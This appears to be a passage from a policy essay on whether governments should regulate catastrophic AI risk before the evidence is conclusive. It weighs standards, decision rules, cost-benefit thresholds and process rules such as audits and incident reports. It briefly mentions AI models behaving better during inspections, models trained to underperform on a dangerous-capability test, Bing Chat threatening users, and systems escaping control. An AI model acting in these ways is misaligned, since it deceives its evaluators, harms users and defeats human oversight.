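General standards for managing risk have existed for years. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, explains how organisations should identify, analyse and evaluate risks, and a companion standard, IEC 31010, describes techniques for doing so. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) drew on IEC 31010 and on methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories to select ten techniques for AI companies. One of them, *bow tie analysis*, puts a feared event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and safeguards marked along the lines between them. They say that AI companies should not skip such obvious steps, but that the techniques are not sufficient for catastrophic risks and companies also need to test for dangerous capabilities.

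Standards bodies have also written documents about AI, though these mostly cover how organisations should work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI systems within an organisation. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and they released a draft on quality management for comment in late 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026. NIST had earlier drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful models.

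None of these documents specifies which test to use or what score would mean a model is too dangerous. An auditor could use them to check that a company has a process for assessing risk and follows it. But a company could follow its process perfectly while relying on a benchmark as flawed as SWE-bench Verified.

### Can a standard come before the science?

Engineers wrote useful standards for steam boilers long before they fully understood why boilers failed. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted rules for building boilers two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers soon published a national code. Scientists developed a good theory of how cracks spread through metal only decades later. Engineers allowed for their ignorance with a large margin of safety. The early code required boilers to be about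 five times as strong as they needed to be at their working pressure, and later editions reduced the margin.

The boiler code is a good argument against waiting for complete knowledge, but the engineers who wrote it had several advantages over people writing AI standards. They could measure pressure in the same units in every factory. Nobody knows what a fivefold safety margin would mean for a benchmark score, since a model that scores 10% may be much more or much less than five times as safe as one that scores 50%. Boilers also exploded often enough for engineers to learn from the wreckage, and they did not behave better during inspections, as an AI model might. An imperfect standard for cyberattacks could improve with experience because, like boiler explosions, they are frequent and mostly survivable, but nobody could learn from an extinction in this way.

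An early standard could also do harm by directing attention to the wrong thing. If a law named one virology test, developers would have a reason to train models to do badly on it or refuse its questions, without making them safer in other respects. Companies might stop paying for tests the law did not mention, and the public might take a pass as proof of safety. A standard built around one benchmark could also be obsolete by the time it is published, since an international standard commonly takes about three years to write and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months.

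Rules for recording tests are safer to set early, because they remain useful when the tests change. A standard could require testers to report the exact version of the model, the tools and computing budget it had, the number of attempts, the safeguards they switched off, and how they counted refusals. Astra's score on practical laboratory knowledge was 63% or 90%, depending on how refusals were counted. These details would let researchers reinterpret old results after finding a flaw, and compare models tested by different laboratories. If a regulator needs a threshold before the evidence is ready, it can give the threshold an expiry date, so that someone has to justify the number again when better tests exist.

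## Should regulation wait for better evidence?

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom asked in his veto message for practices "rooted in science and fact" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

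In the same message, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California should act before a disaster, and complained that the bill covered only the largest models. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that evidence can include theoretical prediction, simulations and comparisons with other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. A few months later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not make them hire auditors.

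Bengio and colleagues call this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks is slow to collect and a major law usually takes years to pass and implement. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. With most dangers, a government that guesses wrong can correct itself later, but it could not do so after human extinction.

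### The case for waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most principled argument for waiting. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government forbids companies to release models that anyone can download. A small firm that had planned to build its product on such a model is entitled to ask why. The government can say only that some experts fear extinction, and the firm can reasonably disagree, since those experts cannot specify how it would happen and their probability estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

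But developers may also impose a risk on other people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. If a model could kill everyone, they would share the danger without most of the benefits, and they could reasonably reject the belief that its developer has it under control. Drug companies must already show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and few people think this violates the companies' freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle favours the small firm only if we presume that its model is harmless to others, which is the point in dispute.

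They also argue that restrictions on AI would be burdensome and would tend to grow. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, calls an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who would not do the harm themselves, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium, which a bomb requires, is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore have to license models, restrict access to them, and perhaps control what researchers publish.

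They cite encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

The argument about burdening the wrong people is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist uses a model to make a virus, the attacker is someone other than the developer, but nobody is more responsible than the developer for a system that escapes and does harm by itself. A law passed after ordinary public debate also wouldn't bypass the normal political process. So a statute against building superintelligence might be extraordinary only because it is precautionary.

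Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. For cyberattacks, that means paying people to report software flaws and using AI to test the defences of hospitals and power grids. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes many such measures as "no regret" policies because they help whatever happens with AI.

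An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future objects that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. That is true of efforts to recover from a disaster, but resilience also includes measures such as DNA screening, which could stop a deadly virus from being made. Narayanan and Kapoor admit a more serious weakness, which is that some measures they favour, such as encouraging competition and open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also concede that the US government has neglected resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A government that rejects restrictions in favour of resilience, but then doesn't fund it, has done nothing to reduce the risk.

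Acting early can also mean losing some of AI's benefits. If better AI would save 100,000 patients a year, a rule that delays it by a year would lead to 100,000 deaths, which are irreversible too. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no reliable way to quantify such losses. They add that early rules can write the wrong categories into law. For example, if a government labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", software that reads scanned forms will face the same rules as software that decides claims.

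Concern about extinction may also draw attention away from harms that AI does now or will do soon. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in some occupations and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophes. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that critics should challenge those terms instead of arguing about probabilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that "speculative" risks can be put in a separate category and given lower priority. How much the two concerns compete depends on the policy. Incident reports can reveal both a biased hiring system and an escaped agent, but a ban on larger models doesn't help someone wrongly denied a loan by an existing system.

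### The case for acting first

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. If the loss is irreversible, regulating too late would be a worse mistake than regulating unnecessarily. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary law, but no one could correct a delay that led to human extinction.

Waiting for a clear warning may also mean acting too late. Suppose a law takes three years to pass and take effect, and the first convincing sign of danger appears two years before the disaster. If the government waits for that sign, the law will take effect a year after the disaster, even if every legislator accepts the evidence at once.

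Laws are not always easy to reverse, however. A large developer that can afford to comply may want to keep a rule that shuts out smaller competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls on AI would become a permanent expansion of government power. Someone who defends early action because it is reversible should therefore support expiry dates and compulsory reviews.

Casper and colleagues add that the evidence may not arrive if governments wait for it. Companies decide what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a faulty design could help an opponent in court. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented harm has no past cases to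 study. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before the launch on which it exploded.

Regulators also depend on what people choose to send them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US federal rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies gain control of regulation through public comments alone, by overwhelming officials with technical information. This finding is compatible with Casper and colleagues' main complaint, which is about information that companies never release.

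### Tobacco, oil and the ozone layer

Casper and colleagues' best-known argument compares calls to wait for more evidence on AI with earlier ones on tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these passages beside one from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, who helped British American Tobacco to delay action when he was its head of research and later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

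The passages sound alike, but the evidence behind them was very different. By 1965 researchers had compared death rates among smokers and non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Researchers could measure how many more smokers died without knowing every step by which smoke damages a cell. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat. The tobacco and oil companies were casting doubt on evidence that already existed, whereas much of the evidence about extinction from AI does not exist yet. Many of the people who doubt this risk also have no financial interest in doubting it.

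AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies, which denied that their products were deadly. The heads of leading AI laboratories have signed a statement that their own products might be deadly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses oil and tobacco as examples too, but it explicitly does not claim that AI companies have the same motives or that AI will follow the same course. The history shows that a company should not control the evidence about whether its own product is safe, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling.

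The ozone layer is a closer comparison. In 1974 chemists predicted that gases called CFCs would damage it. Casper and colleagues cite the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who note that this prediction led people to check for damage. The US banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Governments can therefore act on a theory before they observe the harm. But the chemists could name the gases and the reaction, while nobody can specify how AI would cause extinction.

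Biologists have taken precautions on less evidence. In 1974 they paused some gene-splicing experiments because the work might create dangerous microbes, though it had not done so. The following year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The US government soon issued guidelines, then relaxed them as experience showed that the danger was smaller than feared. So precautions taken without evidence of harm need not be permanent. But the gene-splicing precautions affected a small field whose members had proposed the pause themselves. A pause in AI would cost far more, and many of the companies affected would oppose it.

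### Four ways to decide

A government that decides to act still has to choose between policies without knowing how dangerous AI is. Different decision rules can lead it to different choices. The example below uses invented numbers, and higher is better.

| Policy | Result if advanced AI is controllable | Result if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | −1,000 |
| Require reports | 98 | −700 |
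| Ban more powerful systems | 40 | −300 |

*Expected value* is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 1% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, the expected value of doing nothing is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, compared with about 90 for requiring reports and about 37 for a ban. With these numbers, doing nothing is best if the danger is less than about 0.7% likely, requiring reports is best between 0.7% and 13%, and a ban is best above that. A government that used the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would do nothing, one that used the AI experts' 3% would require reports, and one that used Geoffrey Irving's 50% would impose a ban.

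The *precautionary principle* doesn't require a probability. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes it as moving the burden of proof to those who promote a technology, who would have to show that its benefits justify its spread. Nobody can now prove that a superintelligent system would be safe, so a strict version of the principle requires a ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precautions carry risks too. A ban might delay a cure for cancer, so its supporters can't prove that it is safe either. If the strict version applies to bans as well as technologies, it forbids every choice, including doing nothing.

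*Maximin* means choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst results are −1,000, −700 and −300, so maximin selects the ban, even if the chance of danger is one in a trillion. In his article *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls it a terrible rule for regulation in general. But he thinks it can be attractive when officials cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic, especially if avoiding that case does not require giving up very large gains. Extinction is catastrophic, and many people would say that its probability is unknown. They disagree mostly about the gains. Sunstein points out that a new technology may offer a small chance of a miracle as well as a small chance of a disaster, and supporters of AI expect several enormous benefits.

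Maximin also requires officials to know what each policy would do in the worst case. If a ban in one country moved development to a less careful one, the ban's worst case might be −1,200 rather than −300, and maximin would then select reports.

A *robust* policy is one that does reasonably well under many assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. In the example, requiring reports lowers the result by only 2 points if AI is controllable and raises it by 300 if AI is dangerous. People who disagree about the probability of danger can agree on a policy like that. But if AI is dangerous, the result is still −700, far worse than under the ban. A government that adopts only policies everyone accepts will probably have too little protection if the pessimists are right.

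### When would a $10 billion policy pay?

Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and reduces the risk of extinction by 1%, meaning one hundredth of whatever the risk is. Value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, so that the loss is $8 quadrillion. If *C* is the cost, *r* the proportion by which the policy reduces the risk, and *L* the loss, the policy pays when the probability of extinction is higher than

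p = C / (r × L) = $10 billion / (0.01 × $8 quadrillion) = 1 in 8,000.

The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 30 times that. By their estimate, the policy would prevent an expected loss of $304 billion, but only if it keeps working until 2100. They put the chance of extinction before 2030 at one in a million, so a policy that worked only until then would be worth $80 million, less than it costs.

The policy may cost much more than the government spends on it. If it also delayed medical advances that would have saved a million lives, valuing those lives at the same $1 million each would add $1 trillion to the cost.

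| Reduction in risk | Probability needed at a cost of $10 billion | At a cost of about $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 80 | Cannot pay |
| None, or an increase | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such calculations can justify anything. Some people count everyone who might ever be born as part of the loss. If we add 10 trillion future people at $1 million each, the $10 billion policy is worth its cost once the risk exceeds about 1 in 10 million. If the loss is infinite, any chance of it justifies the policy, as Carpenter and colleagues warned. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God.

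Their objection is right about infinite losses, but it doesn't refute the calculation that counts only people alive today. With a loss of $8 quadrillion, eliminating a one-in-a-billion threat is worth only $8 million, and 0.38% is not a tiny probability. But nobody knows whether the true figure is 0.38% or a thousand times smaller, and the policy is worth its cost only at the higher figure.

The 1% reduction is at least as uncertain as the risk, because there is no data on how often such a policy prevents extinction. The policy might increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is likely for policies that limit powerful AI to a few companies. They expect that many products would then depend on the same model and share its flaws, only those companies' researchers could study the best systems closely, and society would be less prepared if a model leaked. These predictions are also uncertain,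 but the 1% is doubtful even if they are wrong.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the policy lowers the risk by 1% and a 40% chance that it raises it by 1%. The average reduction is 0.2%, and the policy is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1 in 1,600. If the two chances are equal, the average reduction is zero and no level of risk justifies the cost. If the chances are reversed, so that the policy is more likely to raise the risk, then at a risk of 0.38% it causes an expected loss of about $61 billion on top of its $10 billion cost. A higher risk would make that loss larger. Persuading people that the risk is high is therefore not enough to justify a particular restriction.

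Learning whether a policy helps or harms before adopting it can be very valuable. If the two are equally likely, adopting the policy blindly loses $10 billion on average. If research revealed the answer first, the government could adopt the policy only when it helps. At a risk of 0.38%, it would gain $294 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $147 billion. That is an upper limit, because no study could settle the question with certainty, and an answer that came too late would be worth nothing. But a rule that produced even a little of this evidence could be worth far more than it cost.

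### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is the reason to have process rules.

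"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would produce evidence. Governments could set up institutes to study AI risks, require developers to register their most capable systems, including those used only internally, and protect employees who report violations. They could also require developers to document their risk assessments, the computing power they use and their shutdown procedures.

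Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same measures, including transparency rules, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers. They also recommend judging every AI policy partly by whether it helps people gather evidence. So the leading advocates of waiting and of acting both want some regulation now, but they disagree about restrictions.

| Rule | What people could learn | How it could fail |
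|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What a developer's own tests found and what it plans to do about it | The developer describes only what makes it look good |
| Incident reports | How often AI systems get around controls or help attackers | Nobody notices the incident, or the developer plays it down |
| Outside audits | Whether a developer's claims are true and it keeps its promises | Auditors lack access or an agreed method |
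| If-then commitments | What a developer or government will do if a model crosses a threshold | The test misses the danger, or someone moves the threshold |

Disclosure works better if companies face consequences for staying silent. Casper and colleagues propose that courts should be able to compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. A company with unusually thin records would then look careless, so each company would have a reason to keep better records than the others.

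Audits matter because companies do not always keep voluntary promises. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had complied unevenly with their earlier commitments. They also report that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and that there is no standard form of external audit.

An *if-then commitment* sets out in advance what will happen if an AI system shows a particular ability. For example, a law might say that if any model can carry out AI research without human help, its developer must get a licence before training a more capable one. People don't have to agree on the probability of extinction to support such a law. A sceptic who thinks no model will have the ability for 50 years expects the law to place almost no burden on developers until then. Someone who expects it next year gets a law already in force, without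 the three-year delay in the earlier example.

Companies already make such commitments, but they choose the thresholds and can change them. A legislature could fix the thresholds in law. Even then, the commitment works only if the ability appears before the harm and the test detects it. If a test detects four out of five dangerous models, the fifth still receives official approval. That failure rate might be acceptable for crimes that society can survive, but one missed model could be enough to cause extinction.

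Process rules also burden developers. Casper and colleagues argue that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work, and that the worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is more convincing for OpenAI than for a small company without lawyers. Many of the rules therefore apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly improve models by giving them more computing power when people use them, so a threshold based on training may miss some capable systems.

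Some companies fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The opposite danger is that governments will collect reports instead of acting on them, and reporting an escape doesn't prevent another.

Better evidence will also help more with some risks than with others. Incident reports should soon improve estimates of AI-assisted crime. But the sceptics and worried specialists in the adversarial collaboration did not expect events by 2030 to do much to settle their disagreement. Even with excellent reporting rules, governments may therefore have to decide what to do about extinction risk while experts still disagree.

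### What governments have adopted and refused

Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025. The EU had fully adopted nine of their 15 measures and partly adopted five. Canada and the UK had each adopted one, a national AI institute. None of the seven let courts compare developers' records or fully required independent risk assessments.

Since then, governments have mostly added process rules.

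| Government | Adopted | Refused, withdrawn or left voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (2025), on safety plans and incident reports | SB 1047, including its compulsory audits |
| New York | The RAISE Act | Its original definition of critical harm |
| European Union | The AI Act (2024), with duties on safety and transparency | The Code of Practice, which more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025 |
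| South Korea | A law on "high-impact" AI in critical sectors | Incident reporting, absent from the law as passed |
| China | Rules on registering models and labelling AI-generated content | A broader framework for managing AI risks (2025) |
| United Kingdom | An institute that tests models | Testing, which developers agree to voluntarily |
| United States (federal) | Limits on chip exports | President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, withdrawn in January 2025 |

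The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Limits on chip exports are the clearest restriction in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these limits modest and think they do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete US federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, although people with opposite views of AI support all three. None of these measures depends on evidence about extinction, so a lack of such evidence can't explain the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the federal government's difficulty with ordinary lawmaking. They warn that if this continues, officials may eventually have to take the drastic steps that the two writers want to avoid.
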